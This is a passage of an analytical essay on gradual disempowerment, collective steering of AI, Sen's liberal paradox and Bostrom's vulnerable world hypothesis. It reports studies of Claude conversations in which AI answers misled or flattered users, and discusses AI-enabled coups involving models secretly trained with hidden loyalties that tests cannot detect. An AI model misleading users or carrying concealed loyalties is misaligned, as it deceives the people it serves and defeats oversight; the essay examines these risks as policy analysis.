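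Critics also question whether discussion should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an objection by Volpe (2025), who argues that Habermas never thought discussion should be designed to produce consensus. People who disagree about whether an AI system is safe might all sign a statement that safety is important, which would hide their disagreement. Fish and colleagues (2025) analysed an alternative, which is to select several statements that represent people's different opinions in proportion to how many hold them.

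Reaching eight billion people would be much harder than reaching a few thousand. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the bottleneck, because AI can combine thousands of opinions quickly but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion goes on. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could let the florist take part in far more decisions than she has time for, and if she can read what her representative said and switch to another, she has more control over it than over her member of parliament. But if she never checks, the discussion may mostly reflect the opinions of a few AI models. And even if all eight billion representatives agreed to limit superintelligence, governments or a world body would have to enforce the limit.

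## Whether free individual choices can leave humanity unable to steer

People can get their government to enforce a limit on superintelligence only while they still have influence over that government. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people could lose this influence through gradual disempowerment, without anyone seizing it, as companies, officials and private individuals each hand tasks to AI because doing so helps them. If they are right, ordinary free choices lead to this loss of influence by default, and people who protect only individual autonomy may end up with neither autonomy nor collective self-determination.

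### Why institutions serve people now

People influence companies and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. Kulveit and his co-authors think people also have a less visible influence that matters more, because economies, states and cultures can't run without them. Every society so far has needed its members, so it is easy to overlook how much influence this gives them.

Someone in a rich country can buy coffee every morning because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. None of these people has to care about her. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

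States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The co-authors think this need helped bring about public schools and wider voting rights, because rulers wanted educated workers and motivated armies. They point to oil-funded states, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Even a dictator depends on his police, as the march in Leipzig showed.

Cultures depend on people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers has usually declined with them. This has limited how much harm any ideology could do, though not enough to prevent genocide.

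Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left the rest to people, but AI may eventually do the rest too. A state could then fund itself by taxing AI companies and defend itself with machines, and AI systems could keep spreading an idea even if it ruined everyone who believed it.

Norway is a partial counterexample to the claim about oil. It was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a new source of government income. But most Norwegians of working age still have jobs and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

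### Where people choose each step

The table gives examples of choices that Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to make. No one in it wants to weaken humanity, and the AI systems don't have to seek power.

| Who chooses | What they choose | Why it makes sense for them | What people lose together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company director | AI makes the hiring and investment decisions | Rivals that use AI decide faster | Workers' power to strike |
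| A student | She doesn't train for a job that AI may soon do | Her skills might be worthless by the time she graduated | People who could do or check the work |
| A lonely man | He spends his evenings talking to an AI companion | It is patient and always available | Some of the influence people have on each other's views |
| A minister | AI drafts the rules and applies them | It is cheaper and doesn't take bribes | Officials who might object |
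| A general | AI controls the weapons | The enemy may automate first | Soldiers who might refuse an order |

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects something like this to happen even if every AI system does what its user and developer want. In what he calls the baseline scenario, people voluntarily give AI more and more power, and he thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

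Some of these choices are more voluntary than others. The director chooses to automate, but her staff don't choose to lose their jobs. Adopting AI also becomes less of a free choice as more people do it, and the last to adopt it may have no good alternative. Once most conversation and entertainment pass through AI, a man who avoids it may lose touch with his friends. The paper compares this to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts.

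### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the links between the economy, the state and culture can spread a loss of human control from one to the others. The same links also provide some protection, since governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both the law and public opinion about smoking. AI companies could do the same with a much larger share of the world's wealth.

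An attempt to repair one system can also weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs in Uruguay, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income. The florist in Montevideo keeps her customers. But citizens lose some of their leverage over the government because it relies less on their taxes, and it gains leverage over them because it can withhold payments they need. Similarly, regulating AI-made news to protect voters would give the government power over what they know.

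This is a problem for the argument from legal order, because the law meant to protect people who no longer work would come from a state that no longer needed them.

### How people could lose their personal freedom later

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and larger audiences but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. The florist could live comfortably under relative disempowerment. She could vote for politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing laws mean. She would have individual autonomy but almost no influence over where humanity goes.

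Absolute disempowerment would also threaten her freedom. AI businesses might outbid people for land and energy. The law might become so complicated that she couldn't tell what it allowed without asking an AI. Police systems might predict a protest and stop it before it began. In the end, the co-authors write, citizens could be "struggling to maintain basic autonomy and dignity".

The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is harder to establish than the earlier steps. A very rich economy could feed and house eight billion people at a small cost, so there has to be a reason why it wouldn't. The paper's answer is that prices could rise beyond what people could pay, even if nobody were hostile. That is possible, but it requires governments to do nothing while voters go hungry, so it depends on the earlier claim that governments will have stopped listening to them.

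The paper gives no probability for any of this, but it quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw an additional 50% chance that humanity would go extinct by gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI. Most of the critics discussed below would put the chance much lower.

### A hundred people and one decision

A hypothetical example shows how choices that benefit each person can leave everyone worse off. In a town of 100 people, each person decides whether to let AI make a decision for them, such as whom to hire. Anyone who delegates gains 3. But each delegation also makes the town depend slightly less on its residents, and as a result each of the 100 residents, including the person who delegated, loses 0.05. If everyone delegates, each person gains 3 and loses 5.

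| How many of the other 99 delegate | Result for a person who delegates | Result for a person who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.95 | −2 |
| 60 | −0.05 | −3 |
| 99 | −2 | −4.95 |

Whatever the others do, a person gains 2.95 by delegating, because she gets 3 and loses only 0.05. But each delegation takes 0.05 from each of the town's 100 residents, a total loss of 5 for a gain of 3. If everyone delegates, each person ends with 3 − 5 = −2, compared with 0 if nobody delegates.

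The people in the town could easily misread what is happening. Until 60 people have delegated, everyone who has done so is better off than before. At any point, a survey would correctly find that people who use AI do better than people who don't. By the time everyone regrets the outcome, anyone who stopped delegating while the others continued would fall from −2 to −4.95.

The main assumption is that people cannot make binding agreements. If the town council could charge 3 for each delegation, nobody would delegate, and each resident would be 2 better off than if everyone did. A voluntary pact works less well. If some residents promise not to delegate and the rest continue, the members are better off than under universal delegation only if at least 61 people join. With exactly 61, each member ends at −1.95 and each of the 39 outsiders at 1.05, so everyone would rather be an outsider. Kulveit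 and his co-authors see a similar danger for countries. If some hold back to keep their people in charge, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least power.

The result also depends on the numbers. If each delegation also gave everyone 0.03 by making goods cheaper, each person's net loss per delegation would fall to 0.02. Everyone would end with 3 − 2 = 1, so delegating would be good for all of them. In a village of 50 with the original numbers, everyone would end with 0.5. The example shows how a society could fall into this trap, but we can't tell from it whether ours is doing so, because nobody has measured how much other people lose from a real delegation.

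The example also assumes that people decide only once and care only about their own results. If they decided every year and could see what their neighbours had done, a custom of refusing might survive. But the example is too optimistic in assuming that the 100 people could return to 0 whenever they all agreed to stop. In gradual disempowerment, they might already have lost the council through which they could agree.

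### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Researchers have begun to measure how AI affects individual users' judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

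By one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a resident wants to comment on a plan to clear a local forest. An AI might falsely tell her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into caring less about the forest, or write a comment for her that misstates her view.

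Transcripts seldom show what people truly value, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for such harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, a fairly loose test on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to give the user false beliefs. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something don't always come back to tell the AI. About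 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. So did conversations in which a user had adopted a false belief, probably because the user hadn't noticed. Conversations in which users had acted against their values received less approval than average, since many of those users said they regretted it. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

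Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training so that an AI learns to give the kind people like. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used the preference model to select from up to 32 answers to each. Disempowering answers remained about as common as before, so this kind of training wouldn't reliably remove the problem.

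These results support one part of the gradual disempowerment argument, that people will freely choose AI help that weakens their judgement. They provide little evidence about steering, because the study leaves out the kind of delegation in the example of the 100 people. A manager who knowingly lets AI choose all her suppliers, and is pleased with the results, doesn't count as disempowered under the study's definition. Sharma and colleagues note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much disempowerment of the kind they measured, so humanity could lose control of its economy even if every conversation were harmless to the user.

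### Evidence from science

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares what AI does for individual scientists with what it does for scientists as a group. The study examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and checked its judgements against those of experts. Most of these methods were older techniques than today's chatbots. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

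Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to become leaders of a research project, compared with 8.7 for the others. The advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers, which matters because more ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI.

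To measure the breadth of research, Hao and colleagues used each paper's title and abstract to place it in a mathematical space, with papers on similar topics close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, and the narrowing appeared in over 70% of more than 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so they built on a popular result but less on each other's work. The researchers think the main cause is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists away from questions with little data, such as how natural phenomena began.

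This resembles the example of the 100 people, because each scientist gains by using AI while science as a whole may lose breadth. According to a University of Chicago project page, local incentives will probably keep pushing scientists to optimise what they already know unless someone intervenes. The teams behind AI papers also had 31% fewer junior scientists, which could be a small instance of an institution needing fewer people.

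But the study compares papers that used AI with the more than 99% that didn't, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics than it would have without AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and that concentrating on fewer problems can help scientists check results and reach practical solutions sooner.

A narrower field also doesn't show that scientists have lost the power to change course. A government that wants more research into the origins of life can still pay for it. Evidence that people can't steer would have to come from cases where they tried to change direction and failed. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes, how complex legislation becomes, and how much democratic procedures still influence results. The last comes closest to measuring collective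 self-determination.

### Whether people would let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises several objections. One is that humans would still own the companies and data centres, so all income would go to humans unless AI systems earned wages. Even then, people could cheaply make more AI systems until competition drove those wages down. Another is that humans with money would still be the customers, so they would decide which films and news were worth producing.

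The critic accepts that most of this income might go to very few people, and sees gradual disempowerment mainly as a way for power to become concentrated in a few humans, or as a result of misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what people want. The critic guesses that aligned AI is about a tenth as likely to disempower *all* humans as either of those dangers is to cause a disaster.

Defenders of the argument reply that few groups in history have kept political power after losing their economic role. The critic may still be right that a few people would keep their wealth and power, but then most people would have no say in steering humanity, as in the ruler case.

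The critic also doubts that the most powerful people would compete until they lost control themselves. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI. Their leaders deal with each other repeatedly, could ask a truthful AI where they were heading, and would have strong reasons to stop. Reducing the earlier example from 100 people to five supports this objection. Each delegation would then have to lower everyone's result by 1 to produce the same final result of −2, and five people can easily see who has broken an agreement. The objection is weaker if the leaders can't check what happens inside each other's data centres.

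One of the paper's authors replied that the dispute depends partly on what "aligned" means. Gradual disempowerment could still happen if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well. But the author accepted that the argument no longer works if an aligned AI is one that carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection.

The difference matters because a person's own wishes can conflict. A voter may want to know the truth about her country and also want to hear that everything is fine. An AI that grants whichever wish she expresses obeys her, but it will rarely warn her about problems. The approval ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected suggest that many users would choose reassurance.

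The critic then tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models for customers. People increasingly buy AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Those who insist on truthful AI are less keen to use AI or start AI companies, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. People choose which AI to believe, so nobody has to deceive the public as a whole.

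*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might give people more control over results by making better decisions on their behalf. This is a good reason to delegate in many cases, provided people can later take those decisions back, which they can't do in the drift case.

Another objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have better AI to help them. That seems right for harms that appear early, such as users becoming dependent on a chatbot. It is less reassuring if the harm appears late, as it does for the 100 people, or if the process weakens the institutions that would have to respond, and Kulveit and his co-authors fear both.

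### AI agents that bargain for people

The 100 people delegate because they can't make a binding agreement, and AI might help them make one. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, presents AI-assisted bargaining as a decentralised way for people to coordinate. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who affect each other can bargain their way to an efficient result if their rights are clear and bargaining takes no effort or money. In practice it takes a good deal of both, because people have to find each other, agree on terms and check that everyone keeps to them.

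AI agents could do much of this work. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, imagines agents that act as people's "faithful representatives" and can easily mobilise, negotiate and verify on their behalf. Stopping universal delegation is worth 2 to each of the 100 people. If reaching an agreement took each of them effort equivalent to losing 5, they wouldn't bother, but if agents reduced that to 0.1, they would have good reason to try.

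To protect people from free riders, each agent could also promise that its owner will refuse if all the other 99 refuse. Nobody could then profit by staying out, because the agreement would be canceled if even one person did. But one stubborn person could block it or demand payment for joining, and there would be many such people among eight billion. A rule that binds everyone after a majority vote avoids this problem, but it needs a government to enforce it.

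Kulveit and his co-authors recommend developing AI delegates and tools for collective bargaining, so they don't see every use of AI as a step towards disempowerment. They add that making institutions easier for people to influence isn't enough, because a government that followed public opinion more closely would also be more exposed to whatever was shaping that opinion. An AI delegate that learned to please its owner might bargain for what she enjoyed hearing about and neglect what she would want after thinking it over.

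Some people would also have better agents than others. A commenter on Krier's Cosmos Institute essay warned that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforced the rules, so a world of contracts might still favour the rich.

Even perfect agents would need to know each person's rights before they could start bargaining. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre near the florist's shop. The building is worth 300 to the company, and the noise would cost 100 neighbours 2 each, or 200 in total. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the company could pay each of them 2.50 and still come out ahead. If the company has a right to make noise, it builds and pays them nothing, because they would have to offer more than 300 to stop it and quiet is worth only 200 to them. Agents could reach either result within seconds, but they couldn't settle by bargaining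 who has the right. A legislature or a court has to decide that, and the neighbours need some influence over the law to get a fair hearing.

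## Whether steering together costs individual freedom

A law that gives neighbours a right to quiet takes away a company's freedom to make noise. People who worry about such losses often blame majority voting, because 51% of voters can impose their wishes on the other 49%. But even preferences that everyone shares can conflict with individual rights, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970).

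### Sen's liberal paradox

In Econlib's version of Sen's example, Mr. Prude and Mr. Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Mr. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Mr. Lewd enjoy it. Mr. Lewd would most like Mr. Prude to read it, perhaps because he thinks it would do Mr. Prude good, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

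| | Mr. Prude | Mr. Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | No one reads it | Prude reads it |
| **Second choice** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| **Last choice** | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

Society follows two principles. Each man decides whether he himself reads the book, and if both men prefer one outcome to another, society prefers it too. These principles lead to three rankings:

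1. Only Prude may choose between reading the book himself and no one reading it. He prefers that no one reads it.
2. Only Lewd may choose between reading the book himself and no one reading it. He prefers to read it.
3. Both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so society ranks Prude reading it above Lewd reading it.

Society therefore ranks Prude reading the book above Lewd reading it, Lewd reading it above no one reading it, and no one reading it above Prude reading it. This ranking is circular, so no outcome is best. If the two men use their rights, Lewd reads the book, although both would rather Prude had read it.

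In general, no procedure can always find a best outcome if it accepts any combination of preferences, respects unanimous ones, and gives at least two people the final say over one private choice each. Most people want many more rights than that. Pettit thinks of freedom as the absence of anyone who could interfere arbitrarily. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that this kind of freedom is formally so similar to Sen's that it runs into a version of the same paradox.

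The proof doesn't show how often such conflicts occur. They arise only when people care about what others do in private. If each man cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude would not, and both would be satisfied.

One solution is therefore to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. This works well for novels, but AI makes it harder to say what is private. A woman who objects to her neighbour's AI companion is meddling, but she is protecting herself if she objects to his asking an AI how to make a virus more contagious. Someone has to decide which objections count as meddling, and that is a collective decision about individual freedom.

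The two men could also make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not. Both prefer this to each doing as he likes. But Prude would do even better by taking the book home and not reading it, so Lewd would need some way to watch him. Enforcing the deal could take away the privacy that Prude's right was meant to protect.

Robert Nozick, whose framework for utopia also relies on individual choice, thought rights should not be part of society's ranking of outcomes. People exercise their rights first, and society chooses among the remaining possibilities. This removes the contradiction, but people may end up with an outcome that all of them dislike. That hardly matters when the choice concerns one novel, but it matters more when the 100 townspeople each delegate a decision to AI and all end up worse off.

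A fourth solution, which draws on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, is for people to agree on a code of rights and then choose individually within it. Unanimous preferences count when people choose the code, but no longer override individual choices under it. This fits the two goals well, because citizens decide together which AI systems anyone may build, and each person decides whether to use them. How much freedom the code can leave people depends on how much harm one person could do with that freedom.

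### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if one person could do enormous harm. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

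Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known this. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. A government might close every physics department, but some of the dismissed students would work out why, and before long anyone with a grudge could destroy a city.

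The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly today's, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, there is no reliable way to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

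Ordinary policing would not be enough against such a weapon. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use one whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight cities would still be destroyed. If each could kill everyone, police with the same success rate would have about a one in 3,000 chance of stopping them all.

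Bostrom therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It would have to cover every country. A state that refused because its constitution protected privacy would endanger all the others, so Bostrom thinks some scenarios would need strong global governance as well.

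Among black balls, only a weapon that almost anyone could make and use would require the authorities to watch almost everyone. If the danger is that states will strike first in a war, they need treaties and inspectors, and watching private citizens might even make war more likely by strengthening governments. If millions of people each do a little damage, as with greenhouse gases, a government can fine them afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Even for biological weapons, Bostrom suggests a way to get partial protection with less surveillance. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

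Steering together need not restrict individual freedom much, mainly because people can control a dangerous technology at a few laboratories or factories if it has to pass through them. Once everyone has the technology, controlling it restricts freedom far more.

The hypothesis also supports collective self-determination less than it first appears to. Bostrom says that one superpower could in theory prevent devastation by itself if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. People in other countries would have no say in the decision. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh such dangers.

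### Whether the cure is worse than the danger

Robin Hanson doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable in this way. In his 2018 post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. Hanson also worries that people reason badly about extreme cases and may build dangerous institutions in response. His argument is a good reason not to build a panopticon now, but it is a weaker guide to the future because the data end before AI systems could help an amateur write malicious software or plan an experiment.

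*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people would want to use an easily made weapon of mass destruction. That may be right, but the number would have to be extremely small for the risk to be low. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from such weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether destroying it would take thousands of users or just one.

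In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues more directly that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. Governments have killed huge numbers of their own people, and a world government would have to crush anyone who resisted surveillance. To stay in power, it would want nuclear weapons and very capable AI, two of the technologies it was supposed to protect people from. It would also have reason to suppress harmless inventions that might enrich its rivals.

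Tabarrok would rather rely on what he calls antidotes, such as vaccines or protective equipment against an engineered virus. Since nobody can predict which inventions will be dangerous, he favours fast progress on many fronts, so that antidotes arrive before the dangers or soon after them. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered, and that a vaccine has to reach billions of people while a virus has to be released only once. Tabarrok answered that an antidote must be cheap enough to beat the threat. If infecting each person cost $5, a vaccine might have to cost $1 a dose.

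The readers also complained that Tabarrok treats Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation, and one suggested that people might need unusually strong surveillance only for a dangerous period. But whoever ran the surveillance would decide when that period was over. Tabarrok's argument seems right about a permanent world police force but is much less convincing against inspecting a few laboratories. He accepts that moderate policing of the riskiest technologies could do some good.

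Repression might also create the people it is supposed to stop. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* takes this idea from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a young scientist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade. A novel is weak evidence of how many real people would react as she does. But if surveillance turned even one more person in a million against everyone else, it would double the 8,000 in the calculation above.

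Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance to identify the dangerous ones. Governments could then restrict a few lines of research instead of watching everybody. The map would need careful guarding, though, since a terrorist could use it too.

Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that measures to protect humanity could become the practices of "a global security elite" within the existing hierarchy of states. Whoever declares an emergency also decides what counts as a threat to humanity and which freedoms to suspend. People in Uruguay, for example, might find that American or Chinese officials had decided both questions before anyone consulted their country.

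In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) is more hopeful that people could design surveillance to protect liberty. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the typical citizen, yet technology companies have done individuals less harm than he would have expected. Past surveillance systems served the regime that built them and had little outside oversight. Nielsen thinks a better system could divide the work among organisations with different motives and give very strong guarantees of privacy. The comparison with Apple is only partly reassuring, because a worldwide police system, unlike Apple, could arrest people and would have no competitors.

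### How those who steer could become rulers

Private companies could also become too powerful to control. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that people should ask who controls the humans who control AI, as well as whether humans control it at all. He explores what he calls a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, which involves three processes.

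The first is concentration. Governments want growth and fear falling behind other countries, so they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies buy up firms in energy, transport and other industries, then become partners of the security services. Eventually they could disrupt a whole country, as a national strike does, by cutting off the AI its economy depends on.

Second, as in gradual disempowerment, the rich and powerful stop needing everyone else. Carvalho compares this to the fate of Japan's samurai, who lost their place in society once conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat the best swordsmen. Third, human ability falls as people who expect to lose to AI stop learning difficult skills, which would make them even easier to replace.

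Carvalho puts more weight on the people who gain than Kulveit and his co-authors do. His main remedies are competition policy and changes to political institutions. More competition would make it harder for one company to coerce a country, but it could also intensify the race that appeals for pacing are meant to slow.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster route to the ruler case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. The report describes three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

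- **Open loyalty to one person.** A president replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him even when his orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains its models to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. The army then buys them, and they may pass the hidden loyalty on to the models they help to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people can use systems much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

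Under the proposed safeguards against these dangers, developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders test for hidden loyalties, and guard against tampering by their own executives. They would also share powerful capabilities with several independent institutions, such as courts and legislatures, so that no one has them alone. Governments would require military AI to obey the law, whatever its commander wants, and would avoid buying it all from one supplier.

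Some of these safeguards are hard to check, because no test yet reliably detects a well-hidden loyalty in an AI. A rule that AI must obey the law fails if a ruler can rewrite the law, so it works best where courts and elections are still independent.

If governments restricted AI development to a few companies by law, the people in charge of those companies would have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. Two developers would be easier to inspect than 200, and ordinary people would hardly notice the inspectors. But applying the same limit to every developer would be safer than licensing one or two to go ahead alone. Inspectors should also answer to more than one branch of government, and preferably to more than one country.

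### What present proposals would cost

The waiting period that Amodei proposed would apply to companies that train leading models. A florist who uses AI to plan orders would get some improvements a few months late, but she would not have to show anyone her messages. Rules on ordinary users would restrict freedom far more, because a company or government would have to find out who they were and what they asked.

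| Rule | Whom it restricts | What an ordinary user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and a waiting period for leading models | A few companies | Early access to new models |
| A cap on training, with tracking of AI chips | Owners of large computer clusters, and some researchers | More capable models, for as long as the cap lasts |
| Identity checks and monitoring of conversations | Everyone who uses AI | Anonymity and private conversation |
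| Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon | Everyone | Nearly all privacy |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in 2025, is an example of the second row. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped how much computation anyone could use to train a model. The cap would be lower than the estimated amount used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. To verify compliance, governments would track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

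An H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, so 16 of them cost about half a million dollars, and nobody would have to search an ordinary person's flat for a computer that powerful. Many universities and small firms would come under monitoring, but they could still run permitted models. For most people, the inspections would be no more intrusive than those at a chemical plant.

The treaty would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. This ban would restrict liberty much more, because a researcher can do such research with a pencil and paper. Enforcing it could mean questioning scientists about their work and stopping them from publishing it. Bostrom's story of the closed physics departments suggests that some ideas would leak anyway.

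MIRI's draft goes that far because training a dangerous model may take fewer chips over time. If it takes 100,000 chips today and better methods halve the number every year, 12 chips will be enough in 13 years. By then, a rule aimed at large data centres would miss such training, and governments would have to inspect much smaller computers or find another defence. Publishing a model for anyone to download causes the same problem sooner, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Controls on a few developers therefore protect freedom best if they start early and people use the time to prepare.

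The American government's 2026 agreement with the industry is voluntary and much less demanding. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

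The accord barely limits ordinary people's freedom, but it also gives them almost no power to steer the transition to advanced AI. A company can leave if the commitments become inconvenient, and voters can't make it stay. An auditor might discover a secret loyalty in a company's models, which would be valuable, but the accord doesn't give the public or Congress any right to act on the discovery. An overseer the president chooses is also a poor safeguard against a president who wants AI loyal to himself.

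None of these proposals comes close to Bostrom's panopticon, and a legal limit on large developers could give people considerably more control than they have now while reducing their freedom only slightly. A permanent ban would take more from people, since they would lose whatever medicines and inventions the forbidden systems might have produced. They might reasonably accept that loss, but any assessment of a ban should include it.

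### Defence without a central controller

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, tries to avoid the choice between catastrophe and central control. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he proposes "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic and *acc* stands for acceleration. He argues that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect themselves than to attack others. He thinks people are also freer where defence is easy, and gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it stay independent and govern itself locally.

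Clean indoor air shows how this could work. If each person with a new virus infects three others, the outbreak grows quickly. Filters, ventilation and masks that prevented 70% of infections would bring that number down to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. They would work whether the virus arose naturally or was released by a terrorist, and nobody would need to monitor private messages. Buterin also recommends software with fewer security flaws, and tools that let the public judge disputed claims without an official censor. For example, Community Notes, on the social network X, publishes a correction only when users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

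Defences like these are among the most attractive ways to protect both goals. They reduce the harm one person can do, which weakens the case for watching everyone. Assadi likewise thought an advantage for defenders could let a country choose its own direction without a world government.

Nielsen points out that markets supply too little protection when many of the people who benefit don't pay for it. A restaurant that installs good air filters, for example, protects everyone its customers will later meet, but only its customers pay. He notes that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has solved this problem, and suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps including a tax on dangerous AI. A legislature would have to set the tax and could change it later, so this would be a modest form of steering.

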